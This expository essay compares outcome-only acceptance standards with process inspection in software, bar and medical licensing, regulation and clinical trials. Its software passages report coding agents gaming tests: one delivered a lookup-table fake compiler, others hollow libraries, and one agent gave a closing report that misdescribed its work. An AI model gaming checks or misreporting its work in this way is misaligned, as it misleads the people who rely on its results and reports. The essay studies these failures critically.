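# Outcome-only acceptance standards in law, medicine and software, and what they miss

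## What does it mean to accept something on results alone?

An acceptance standard is the rule an institution uses to decide whether people may rely on a person, a product, a piece of work or a decision. Bar examiners apply one when they license a lawyer, drug regulators when they approve a medicine, software teams when they add a change to a shared program, and courts when they enter a verdict. Some standards rest on results, such as whether the candidate got enough answers right or the patients lived longer. Others require someone to look at how the results came about. The choice is an old subject in law and regulation, but it has become pressing for AI because coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) can produce more code than any developer can review. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers then fall back on automatic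 tests as their only check.

A case small enough to work through by hand shows what is at stake. A customer wants a program f and supplies three tests: f(2) = 4, f(3) = 9 and f(5) = 25. Two programmers deliver these:

```
Program A:   return x * x

Program B:   if x == 2: return 4
             if x == 3: return 9
             if x == 5: return 25
```

Both programs pass all three tests, so a customer who looks only at test results has no reason to prefer either. Anyone who reads the code can see that program A squares its input while program B looks up three stored answers, so given 4, program A returns 16 and program B returns nothing.

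In *Automatic Programming* (2024), Lyu, Ray and colleagues use nearly the same pair of programs to explain how automatic bug repair goes wrong. Their faulty program adds the input to itself, which gives the right answer for 2 and the wrong one for 3. A poor repair tool replaces the sum with stored answers for 2 and 3, while a good one changes the plus sign to a multiplication sign. They point out that the poor repair is always possible, because someone can write a program that consists of any finite list of inputs and expected outputs. A fourth test, f(4) = 16, would expose program B, but a programmer who knew about it in advance could pass it by adding one line.

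Zhao and colleagues watched a coding agent do this on a large scale. The task was to write a compiler for the C language, which translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines, and delivered a "compiler" that looked up each test program and printed the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose between the attempts by visible score, so it kept the fake. Reading the code would have exposed the fake, but the hidden tests also exposed it, and they too check only results.

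A program can also pass its tests legitimately and still be wrong. In another example from Lyu and colleagues, a program takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. They supply six tests of the kind a sensible developer would write, and once they fix the one bug those tests reveal, the program passes all six. It still calls sides of 1, 2 and 5 a scalene triangle, which is impossible, because none of the tests uses positive lengths that can't form a triangle. Accepting something that should have been rejected is a false acceptance, and this is common with AI-written code. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 34.4% of coding agents' test-passing runs broke a requirement of the task.

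### Outputs, outcomes and what there is to inspect

The output is what the thing under test produces, such as an exam answer, a patch or a diagnosis. The outcome is the effect in the world that people care about, such as whether patients live. An output can pass its test without leading to the outcome people want. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not easily open, and manufacturers complied. As the legal scholar Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, adults struggled with the containers too, and many left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. The cap was the output, and it passed its test with children, but the outcome was whether children swallowed the pills.

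Under an outcome-only standard, an institution looks at results, whether outputs on a test or measured outcomes, and not at how anyone reached them. The name is a little generous, since many such standards never get as far as outcomes. Process inspection is the examination of how a result came about, and an inspector has three kinds of material to work with:

- Stated reasons are the account a decision-maker gives of a decision, which may differ from what caused it.
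- Observed conduct is what a person or system visibly did on the way to the result, for instance the questions a trainee lawyer put to a client or the commands an agent ran.
- Internal workings are the parts that produced the result, like the lines of program B or the equipment in a factory.

Software can pass its tests without being what was asked for, as an experiment at Microsoft shows. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a set of reusable parts that other programs can call. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour. A library's behaviour can be observed only when a program uses it, so the tests ran against a small demonstration program. Eleven of the eighteen runs scored 221 or 222. In four of those, the demonstration called the library. In the other seven, the agent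 had written at least some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration and left the matching part of the library unused or missing.

The researchers confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and running the tests again. In one sound delivery, 12 of the 29 tests on column resizing failed. In a hollow one with the same perfect score, all 29 still passed, because the library had been doing nothing. The agents' closing messages did not help to tell the two kinds apart. One agent reported a finished set of table components with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines with no library in it.

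A correct result can come from improper conduct. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines records of an AI agent working on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database and the agent's final message. In 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect score, the agent broke at least one required procedure, such as asking for confirmation or checking an action afterwards. Whether that matters depends on the rule's purpose. Skipping a confirmation does no harm when the customer wanted the change anyway, and a benchmark that scores only the end state counts every such case as a success.

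Some evaluators choose on principle to judge conduct rather than reasons. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, relies on externally observable traces. It leaves aside the model's chain of thought, the text the model writes before its answer, on the ground that this text does not always reflect how the model reached the answer.

### Persons, products, pieces of work and decisions

What an inspector can see depends on what is being accepted. Nobody can directly inspect how a lawyer thinks, so examiners judge written reasoning and supervisors judge conduct, and the licence they grant then covers decades of cases that none of them has seen. A product exists in many copies, so inspectors have to check both that the design works and that each copy matches it. A single piece of work, such as a patch or a legal brief, is easier to inspect because a reader can go through all of it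 before anyone relies on it. A single decision may have no measurable outcome. After a criminal verdict, for example, often no later event reveals whether the defendant committed the crime.

| Institution | What it accepts | Results it relies on | What anyone inspects besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Person | Number of right answers | Nothing about how the candidate chose |
| Essay exam | Person | Conclusions in the answer | Stated reasons on the page |
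| Supervised practice | Person | Finished documents | Observed conduct with clients and opponents |
| Randomised trial | Product | Outcomes in patients with and without the treatment | Conduct of the trial and its data; the drug's mechanism is secondary |
| Factory inspection | Product | Tests on a sample from each batch | Internal workings: plant, equipment, procedures, training |
| Test suite | Piece of work | Passes and failures on automatic checks | Nothing |
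| Code review | Piece of work | Test results, where there are any | Internal workings (the code) and the author's description of it |
| Jury verdict | Decision | The verdict itself | Conduct of the trial, but usually not the jury's reasons |
| Reasoned judgment | Decision | The order the court makes | Stated reasons, which a higher court can review |

Few of these institutions use a pure form of either standard. The bar exam is the clearest mixture. The *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) sets out the make-up of the newest exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes licensing tests for American lawyers. Standalone multiple-choice questions carry 49% of the score, sets of questions about a common scenario 21%, and longer practical tasks 30%. Much of the work in each of the last two is written. Two graders mark each written answer against a rubric. They do not grade what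 the candidate types in the on-screen notepad, so working counts only if the candidate includes it in the answer. NCBE also investigates applicants' character on behalf of the states, by inspecting their past conduct rather than by setting an exam.

According to the State Bar of California's *Exam Content Instructions by Question Type*, an essay that contains only conclusions earns "little or no credit", even if they are correct. This goes well beyond an outcome-only standard. But the reasons are in a sense one more output, because the grader sees only what the candidate chose to write. A candidate who guessed the conclusion and then found an argument for it can get the same marks as one who reasoned towards it.

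Oregon has a route to a law licence that assesses conduct more directly. The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026) requires at least 675 hours of work under a supervising attorney, eight pieces of written work, two client interactions and two demonstrations of negotiating skill. Examiners assess the portfolio. In the programme's first year nobody finished in under seven months, and the average was eleven. Candidates can transfer a Uniform Bar Exam score to other states that use the exam, but passing Oregon's programme makes them eligible only in Oregon. That may be partly because the programme is new, but a score on a common scale is also easier for outsiders to accept than one supervisor's record of how a candidate behaved.

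Medicines are checked on both results and process. A randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment, can show that a drug works before anyone understands why. The approval process also covers whether the manufacturer follows production rules, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out in its *Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Regulations*. The agency explains in *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* that testing alone is "not adequate to ensure quality". A manufacturer might test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, since testing destroys the tablets and the batch is meant for patients. The rest of the assurance has to come from clean premises, calibrated equipment, trained staff and procedures that give the same result each time.

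Process inspection can also go wrong, by rejecting good products because of how they were made. If a company breaks these manufacturing rules, every drug it makes legally counts as "adulterated", even one that fully meets its specification. The FDA usually advises patients to keep taking such medicines, because stopping could do them more harm.

In code review, another developer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* has reviewers ask whether the description of the change makes sense, whether the pieces of code interact sensibly and whether the code is too complex. Reviewers can answer these questions without knowing what the author was thinking, so they would reject program B whether its author was lazy, dishonest or a machine.

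### Performance standards and design standards

Regulators distinguish performance standards, which set a result and let the firm choose the method, from design standards, which prescribe the method. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) uses car exhaust as an example. A regulator can limit tailpipe emissions or require every car to have a specific type of catalytic converter, a device that makes exhaust less toxic. An inspector enforces the limit by measuring the exhaust, and the converter requirement by checking that the part is installed.

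A performance standard is thus an outcome-only standard for firms. A design standard resembles process inspection, except that the regulator decides on the right method beforehand, while a code reviewer or essay examiner has to judge whatever method the programmer or student used.

In practice the two kinds of rule differ by degree. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a report on a workshop of American regulators and researchers, describes them as the ends of a spectrum. A rule might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, which leaves it a great deal of freedom, or to keep them at least three feet from the track, which leaves it little. Passenger trains in the United States fall under both kinds of rule, since the cars must have a design that absorbs the energy of a crash and must absorb a set amount of it in tests. An American court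 remarked in 1988 that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring cars to have lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared equipment may one day let drivers see in the dark more cheaply, and the wording of the rule would then matter a good deal.

The usual argument for performance standards is that they leave firms free to innovate. Firms know their own plants better than a regulator does, so they can find the cheapest way to reach the target and switch when someone invents a better one. A design standard can lock in an old technology and guarantee its seller a market. American policy has favored performance standards for decades. A 1993 executive order directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, and it was still in force when Montgomery and colleagues wrote in 2019.

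Agencies still write design standards. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that it is easier to confirm that a part is present than to measure what a firm achieves. Small firms may also prefer a plain instruction to the cost of working out their own solution. A stronger reason, and the decisive one on my reading of the workshop's discussion, concerns rare disasters.

A regulator can monitor a smokestack continuously to see whether the firm keeps to its limit. It can't measure the risk of a reactor meltdown this way, so it must rely on a predictive model, often one the firm built. A workshop participant warned that such models can lead to "legitimate self-delusion". Coglianese and Nash report that a design standard might be the better choice where the risk is high and an existing technology works well.

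A performance standard also covers only what its writers thought to measure. The first American tests of air bags used dummies the size of an average man, and air bags that passed turned out to put children and smaller adults at additional risk. Firms can also exploit this gap, as Volkswagen did when it evaded American limits on diesel emissions for seven years.

Little is known about how the two approaches compare in practice. Coglianese and Nash searched the academic literature and asked colleagues, the workshop's participants and an international mailing list on regulation, but found no systematic study that compared the effects of performance standards with those of other kinds of rule. In the later essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural".

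## What do licensing exams for doctors and lawyers predict, and what do they miss?

Examiners have to infer from a few days of answers how a candidate will treat patients or clients in later practice.

### From a few hundred answers to a career

Inferring from a passing score that a candidate is safe to practise depends on four conditions. Graders must score the answers consistently. The candidate's score on these questions must reflect the score they would get on all the questions the examiners might have set. That broader score must correlate with better work in practice, and the passing mark must separate people who are safe to practise from people who aren't.

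Statistics can show how closely a score on one set of questions reflects how a candidate would do on all the questions examiners could ask. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to 70% of those questions, and the examiners draw 200 at random. The standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the candidate will score between 64% and 76% about 95 times in 100. A longer exam narrows that range, but the calculation still covers only how well someone answers exam questions. Showing that the score predicts how well they will practice requires separate evidence.

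Most American lawyers spend four years at college and three at an accredited law school before they sit the bar exam, and doctors must earn a medical degree. When someone with that schooling answers a question correctly, they probably also know many related things that nobody asked about. A student also can't memorise every question that might come up, so learning the subject is usually the easier way to pass, whereas the coding agent that Zhao and colleagues watched could pass its tests by storing the answers.

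How much evidence supports the step to practice? Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, reviewed a decade of research on licensing exams in the health professions. They used a standard framework with five kinds of evidence:

- content: whether the questions resemble the work
- response process: whether candidates and graders handle the exam as its designers intended
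- internal structure: whether the results are reliable and free of bias
- relationship to other variables: whether scores track things like patients' outcomes
- consequences: what changes because the exam exists

Only 24 of the 73 papers in the review contained any such evidence, and the rest were mostly opinion and description. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with rates of complaints, but the reviewers found no causal evidence. Even a strong correlation would not show that introducing an exam improves care, because medical schools might have produced the same doctors without one.

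### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Several larger studies have appeared since that review. Most doctors in the United States qualify through the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Norcini and colleagues, in *The Associations Between United States Medical Licensing Examination Performance and Outcomes* (2023), matched the scores of 1,765 family doctors and general internists to 196,881 hospitalisations in Pennsylvania from 2017 to 2019 for heart failure, heart attack, stroke, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 5.5% lower odds that the patient died in hospital. (About two-thirds of doctors score within one standard deviation of the average.) Patients of higher-scoring doctors also went home slightly sooner, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to matter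 in practice.

Patients in the same hospital share its nurses, equipment and specialists, so ignoring the hospital can make its effect look like the doctor's. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) therefore reanalyzed the Pennsylvania data with a model that accounts separately for patients, doctors and hospitals. The analysis covered 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 6% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval, 1% to 11%). Because the data were the same, this checks the earlier method but does not independently confirm the result.

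In the same study, most of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying was between patients of the same doctor, which a doctor's exam score can't predict. About 5% was between doctors and 12% between hospitals. Exam scores alone explained about 1% of the variation. Adding the patients' diagnoses, age and other characteristics raised this to 14%.

In that sample, 2.7% of the patients died. A 6% reduction in the odds lowers that to a little over 2.5%, or about 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. The difference is small for a patient choosing between two doctors, but it adds up across a country's hospitals. Abulela and colleagues point out that the true relationship may be stronger, because people who never passed the exam never became doctors and so do not appear in the data. Nearly all research of this kind has the same gap, because licensing boards use the exam to keep out the weakest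 candidates and researchers can compare only those who passed.

In *Journal Club*, the critic who writes the blog The Sheriff of Sodium raises objections to the original Pennsylvania study. Some concern its authors, who were affiliated with the National Board of Medical Examiners, one of the bodies behind the exam. Candidates' fees paid for the research, and no outside group can repeat it because nobody else has every doctor's scores. The critic does not allege misconduct, but worries that researchers make many defensible choices in such an analysis and may, without noticing, prefer those that favor their employer. When 29 teams analysed the same dataset on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, they reached 29 different results. The reanalysis also came from within the National Board, so it does not remove this worry.

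The more serious objections concern how to interpret the results. The study assigned each outcome to one attending doctor, even though many people treat a hospital patient, including emergency doctors, radiologists, specialists and whoever is on call at night. Training hospitals also use exam scores to choose their trainees, so a slightly higher score can lead to better training and then to a better job. Patients may benefit from those advantages rather than from whatever the exam measured. The critic also found it hard to justify leaving out hospitalists, doctors who work only with hospital patients.

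*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) is a national study of 6,898 hospitalists who finished their training between 2016 and 2018. The exam was the one that the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) sets for doctors who want to be certified as specialists in internal medicine, a step beyond the licence. The study examined 455,120 hospitalisations of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. It compared doctors within the same hospital, so the result could not come from high scorers working at better hospitals.

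Within seven days of admission, 3.5% of all patients died. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die in that time than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days of discharge. At thirty days, they were only 3.5% less likely to have died, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

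Better early training could still explain some of this, and here too the examiners were involved in the research. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) identifies the study's lead author as one of the board's own senior researchers, and quotes a co-author from Harvard as saying that the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". An observational study can't establish that, but the agreement between two different exams, in two different groups of doctors, makes it hard to dismiss medical exams as academic exercises.

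### Supervisors' ratings

Gray and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative to an exam, asking the people who have watched the doctor work. American training programmes rate every trainee twice a year on "milestones", descriptions of behaviour that run from novice at level 1 to expert at level 5, in medical knowledge, patient care, professionalism, communication and two other areas. These ratings might be expected to predict more than an exam does, because supervisors have years of contact with a trainee and examiners have a few days.

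Supervisors' ratings predicted none of the hospital outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings died within seven days 2.7% more often than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference well within the range of chance. Ratings for medical knowledge, which are supposed to measure much the same thing as the exam, did no better. The confidence interval for the overall rating ran from 5.2% fewer deaths to 10.6% more, so a small benefit is possible, but the study gives no reason to prefer supervisors' ratings to exam scores for predicting which doctors will keep patients alive.

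In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) measured a different outcome, patient complaints, and got a different result. They studied 9,340 doctors who finished training between 2015 and 2019. For each doctor, they found the lowest rating for professionalism or communication six months before the end of training, then counted complaints during the first year of practice, giving more weight to recent and severe ones.

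| Lowest rating for professionalism or communication | Doctors | Doctors with a high complaint score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 (novice or beginner) | 716 | 34 | 4.7% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 (competent) | 3,853 | 158 | 4.1% |
| 4.0 (proficient, the target for graduation) | 3,617 | 105 | 2.9% |
| 4.5 to 5.0 (expert) | 1,154 | 19 | 1.6% |

After adjustment for specialty, age and other differences, doctors below the target had about 1.2 times the odds of a worse complaint score. Ratings for medical knowledge were less strongly linked to complaints. Han and colleagues relate their result to earlier work by Papadakis and others, who found that performance in medical school was associated with later discipline by medical boards. Supervisors and teachers seem to notice something about how a doctor treats people that later appears in reports from patients and regulators.

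These ratings would be a poor basis for refusing someone a licence, though. More than 95% of the doctors in the lowest group did not have a high complaint score. Of the 316 doctors who did, 124 had met or exceeded the target on every professionalism and communication rating. Nearly half of all the doctors were still below the target on at least one of those ratings six months before the end of training, and all of them went on to complete it. The researchers acknowledge that supervisors may be lenient, and they warn against passing along trainees who underperform. Unlike an anonymous exam grader, a supervisor who fails a trainee has to defend the decision to someone they have worked with for years. This research also involved interested parties, since some of the researchers worked for the body that runs the milestones and others for the university that developed the complaint system.

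British evidence complicates the idea that exams predict competence while supervisors predict conduct. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) linked the results of two sets of postgraduate exams to sanctions by the General Medical Council, which can warn, restrict, suspend or strike off a doctor. Some exams were multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In others, examiners watched the candidate deal with cases. The clinical test for family doctors, for example, lasts three hours and has actors play patients in 13 consultations.

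Doctors with marks at the 2.5th percentile were about twelve times as likely to be sanctioned as doctors at the 97.5th. The relationship held over the whole range of marks, so it was not due to a few very weak candidates. The multiple-choice and clinical exams each improved the prediction, and the clinical exams predicted sanctions significantly better. Only 1.6% of registered doctors were sanctioned over the study's roughly eight years, so most doctors with poor marks were not sanctioned.

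Observed conduct was the better predictor of sanctions in Britain, where the examiners had no stake in the candidate and every candidate faced similar cases. It predicted nothing in the American hospital study, where the observers were the trainees' own supervisors and each trainee had met different patients. This contrast fits the idea that process inspection works better when the inspector is independent and the cases are standard. But it is only suggestive, because no study here varied these conditions one at a time and the studies measured different outcomes.

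### Bar exams and the discipline of lawyers

No one keeps records of lawyers' results comparable to hospital death records. Wins and losses are a poor measure of a lawyer's work because the result doesn't always match the strength of the case, and many lawyers never go to court. Researchers have mostly used professional discipline instead.

Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California from 1975 to 2016. They concluded that lawyers with weaker exam results were more likely to face discipline or lose their licence, and that a lower passing mark would probably lead to more misconduct. They had no access to individual scores, so they estimated them using the entrance-test scores of students at each lawyer's law school. They did not infer that poor exam performance causes misconduct.

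*Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* (2022), an article that argues against the bar exam, reviews this study along with two that used lawyers' actual records. In Tennessee, lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Connecticut showed a similar pattern, but the researchers there also had data on grades, law schools and entrance-test scores. After they accounted for all of these, only grades and law school rank had an independent effect. Discipline falls mainly on lawyers who work alone or in small firms, where nobody else returns a client's calls when the lawyer is busy, and graduates of lower-ranked schools more often work in these settings.

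The same article reports that only 4% of Connecticut's disciplinary cases concerned competence. The most common violations involved communication, diligence, fees, conflicts of interest and the safekeeping of clients' property. A closed-book exam on legal rules tests almost none of this. The bar exam looks weak when researchers judge it by disciplinary records partly because it was never designed to detect these failings.

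The best causal evidence comes from four states that abolished "diploma privilege" in the 1980s. The privilege had let graduates of a local law school practise without taking a bar exam. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) compared graduates of the affected schools before and after the change, using lawyers in nearby states as a control group. This avoids the problem that candidates who fail the exam never practise, because the earlier graduates include people who would have failed.

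The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years, and then a gap opened. According to the article's conclusion, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021), the requirement reduced the share of lawyers sanctioned within 25 years from 5.1% to 3.9%, or about one fewer sanctioned lawyer for every 80 licensed.

The delay is surprising, since what a lawyer learned for the exam should matter most at the start. It may reflect how rarely young lawyers get into trouble. In California, Anderson and Muller found virtually no discipline in the first ten years of practice. A more serious limitation is that the four states changed other rules at about the same time, such as adding an ethics exam or barring applicants with felony convictions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from checking applicants' past conduct rather than from the bar exam.

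Wisconsin still has a diploma privilege, which lets graduates of its law schools practice without taking the bar exam. *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports that lawyers admitted this way are publicly disciplined at the same rate as the state's other lawyers. Together, the results suggest that the bar exam prevents some misconduct, but not much.

The bar exam also keeps out fewer law graduates than people tend to think. Only 40.7% of candidates passed California's exam in July 2018, but most states let people retake it without limit. Nearly 90% of Americans who graduated from accredited law schools in 2017 passed a bar exam within two years. Those who never pass are disproportionately people who can't afford more months of study, and being able to afford them has little to do with whether someone would make a good lawyer.

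Researchers in Nevada used ratings of lawyers' skills, a more direct measure than discipline. The project grew out of a disagreement between Rick Trachok, who worked with Nevada's bar examiners, and David Faigman, a law professor who had argued in the press that California's exam fails too many graduates (UC Law SF, 2025). The researchers obtained the exam results of 524 recently admitted lawyers. Supervisors, colleagues and judges rated the lawyers on 26 skills, using a five-point scale that described each level of performance.

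A lawyer whose first exam score was one standard deviation higher received ratings about 0.1 points higher from supervisors and 0.2 points higher from judges. Colleagues' ratings did not differ. The practical part of the exam, in which candidates carry out a task like those a new lawyer would be given, predicted ratings no better than the multiple-choice part. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict who will be an effective lawyer.

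That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. The lawyers nominated their own raters, and few people nominate a supervisor who thinks badly of them. Only 37% of those invited took part, and all of them had eventually passed the exam. Each of these factors would tend to make a real relationship harder to detect. The exam score also explained up to 12% of the variation in some ratings, a correlation of about 0.35, which is respectable for a single test taken years earlier.

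Lawyers may also not retain what the exam measures. Foster (2021) gave a simulated version of the multiple-choice section to 16 lawyers with a professional reputation as "super lawyers". None passed, and those who had practised longest did worst. The sample was small, and the lawyers had no reason to prepare or try hard. Practising lawyers can look up rules, though, and the profession's own standards allow them to become competent in a new field by studying it.

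Such dissatisfaction has led some states to assess how candidates work. Nevada's supreme court approved a new licensing exam in May 2025. *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering* (Weatherford, 2025) reports that candidates will have to work with clients under a licensed lawyer's guidance. Oregon goes further with a portfolio of supervised work. Both approaches cover things the written exam misses, such as how a candidate talks to a client.

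It is not known whether Nevada's and Oregon's licensing routes predict better. If discipline is the measure, this may stay unknown for a long time, because few lawyers are disciplined in their first decade. The medical evidence suggests some caution, since supervisors in both states may be as reluctant to fail a candidate as hospital supervisors are. Oregon sensibly has separate examiners assess the portfolio, but they still depend on material that the candidate and supervisor produced together.

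The review of applicants' character is older than either programme and has no better support. Rozema leaves it to future research to determine how much the applicants whom reviewers consider questionable overlap with the lawyers who later face discipline. The medical studies suggest that past conduct carries some information, but they do not show that a committee can extract it by reading an application.

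### Does a pass mean the same for a language model?

Language models now pass professional exams, but the evidence above does not justify interpreting their scores as we would a person's. Validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the exam itself, and in the framework that Archer and colleagues used, the evidence for an interpretation holds "only for some well-defined population". Every study in this section followed people. The finding that a higher score goes with 6% lower odds of death compares doctors who had all been through medical school and hospital training, so it gives no estimate for a system that has done neither.

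The assumption about memory fails first. A model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text may include old exam questions, close variants and published explanations of the answers. A model could memorise enough of these to pass, which a student couldn't realistically do. A high score could then come from knowledge of medicine, familiarity with the questions, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

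Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models work out the answers to medical questions or rely on familiar wording. They took multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". The clinical facts stayed the same, so someone who had worked out the answer should see that it was missing and choose the new option. A model that had learned to associate certain wordings with certain answers would have nothing familiar to choose. The models scored lower on the altered questions.

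The drop in scores is good evidence that the original scores overstated how well those models could handle an unfamiliar question, but weaker evidence that they were not reasoning. The altered question is harder for anyone, because the candidate has to rule out every remaining option and can no longer pick the one that looks right. Doctors would need to answer the same altered questions to show how much of the drop was peculiar to models. Much stronger models have also appeared since, so the size of the drop can't be used to judge current systems. The method remains useful because examiners can easily apply it to any new model.

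Even a model that passed the altered exam would lack the rest of what examiners take for granted in people. They don't test whether a doctor will notice that a chart belongs to a different patient, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam would notice. A model can have one of these abilities without the other. Its mistakes can also affect more patients. A doctor with a mistaken belief about one drug endangers that doctor's own patients, while a model used at a thousand hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them.

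Researchers would have to gather the same kind of evidence for models that exists for doctors. A hospital system could compare deaths and readmissions among similar patients whose doctors used models with different exam scores, much as Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital. If patients did better when their doctors used higher-scoring models, that would justify some of the trust people already place in the exam. A more direct approach would be to skip the exam and test the model's effect on patients, as regulators require for a new drug.

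## What have clinical trials caught, and what have they let through?

A drug regulator has an advantage over an exam board because it can require an experiment that measures the outcome itself. Some patients get the drug, others don't, and researchers count how many in each group die, recover or fall ill.

### How a randomised trial works

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new pill prevents deaths after a heart attack. It could compare patients who take the pill with patients who don't, but doctors decide who takes it. The comparison would make the pill look dangerous if doctors kept it for their sickest patients, and better than it is if they withheld it from the frail. A randomised trial deals with this problem and several others in six steps.

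1. Before the trial starts, the researchers write down who may take part, which result they will count and how they will analyse it. The chosen result is the primary endpoint, for instance death from any cause within a year. A team that tests 20 unrelated results at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive, so it can't be free to pick its endpoint afterwards.
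2. Chance assigns each patient to a group. The groups then differ only by luck in age, severity of illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. The larger the trial, the smaller these differences tend to be.
3. One group gets the pill. The control group gets a placebo (a dummy pill) or an existing treatment over the same period, which shows how many patients would have died or recovered anyway.
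4. Neither the patients nor the staff know who is taking what. This is called blinding. Without it, patients who knew they had the real pill might report feeling better, and doctors might watch them more closely.
5. While the trial runs, a committee examines the results at planned intervals and can stop it early. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce an alarming difference, so the usual stopping rules demand stronger evidence early on than near the end.
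6. The researchers compare everyone by the group that chance assigned, even patients who stopped taking the pill. People often stop because they feel ill, so leaving them out would make the groups unequal again.

These steps rule out every explanation for a difference between the groups except the pill and luck, and the researchers can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that large. None of the steps concerns how the pill acts in the body. Regulators therefore judge the drug by its results, but they can trust those results only if the researchers followed the procedure.

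### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats, in which the lower chambers contract before they have filled. Extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats died suddenly more often than others. By the 1980s, they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many prescribed them, believing this would prevent sudden deaths.

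The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. According to the registry record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 to compare three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, with a placebo. Participants had survived a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each patient tried the drugs openly before randomisation, and only those in whom a drug had the effect doctors wanted entered the comparison.

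In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports final totals of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
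| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, random assignment would have put about 45 of the 89 deaths in the drug group. The actual split was 63 to 26, and chance would produce one that uneven less than once in 10,000 trials.

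In ordinary practice, without a control group, a doctor could hardly have noticed the excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the treated and control groups, so they gave no warning. The doctor would have seen a steadier heartbeat on the monitor and, now and then, the death of a patient who was already at high risk.

The number of additional deaths was reason enough to stop, even though the investigators could not explain those deaths when they published the final figures. The trial of moricizine continued until August 1991, when the investigators stopped it too because of excess deaths.

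### Other treatments that trials overturned

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with the radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. They believed that removing more tissue would leave less cancer behind. An American trial that began in 1971 compared this operation with less extensive surgery in 1,665 women. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) reported no significant survival advantage from the radical operation. The trial could not exclude a difference of a few percentage points, but surgeons had expected a much larger benefit from such a disfiguring operation.

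Both observation and theory suggested that beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots and other vegetables that the body turns into vitamin A, might help prevent lung cancer. People who ate more fruit and vegetables got less of it, and beta-carotene is an antioxidant, which might protect cells from damage. Researchers in Finland gave supplements or a placebo to 29,133 male smokers for five to eight years. They reported in *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994) that men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer and 8% higher mortality than men who didn't.

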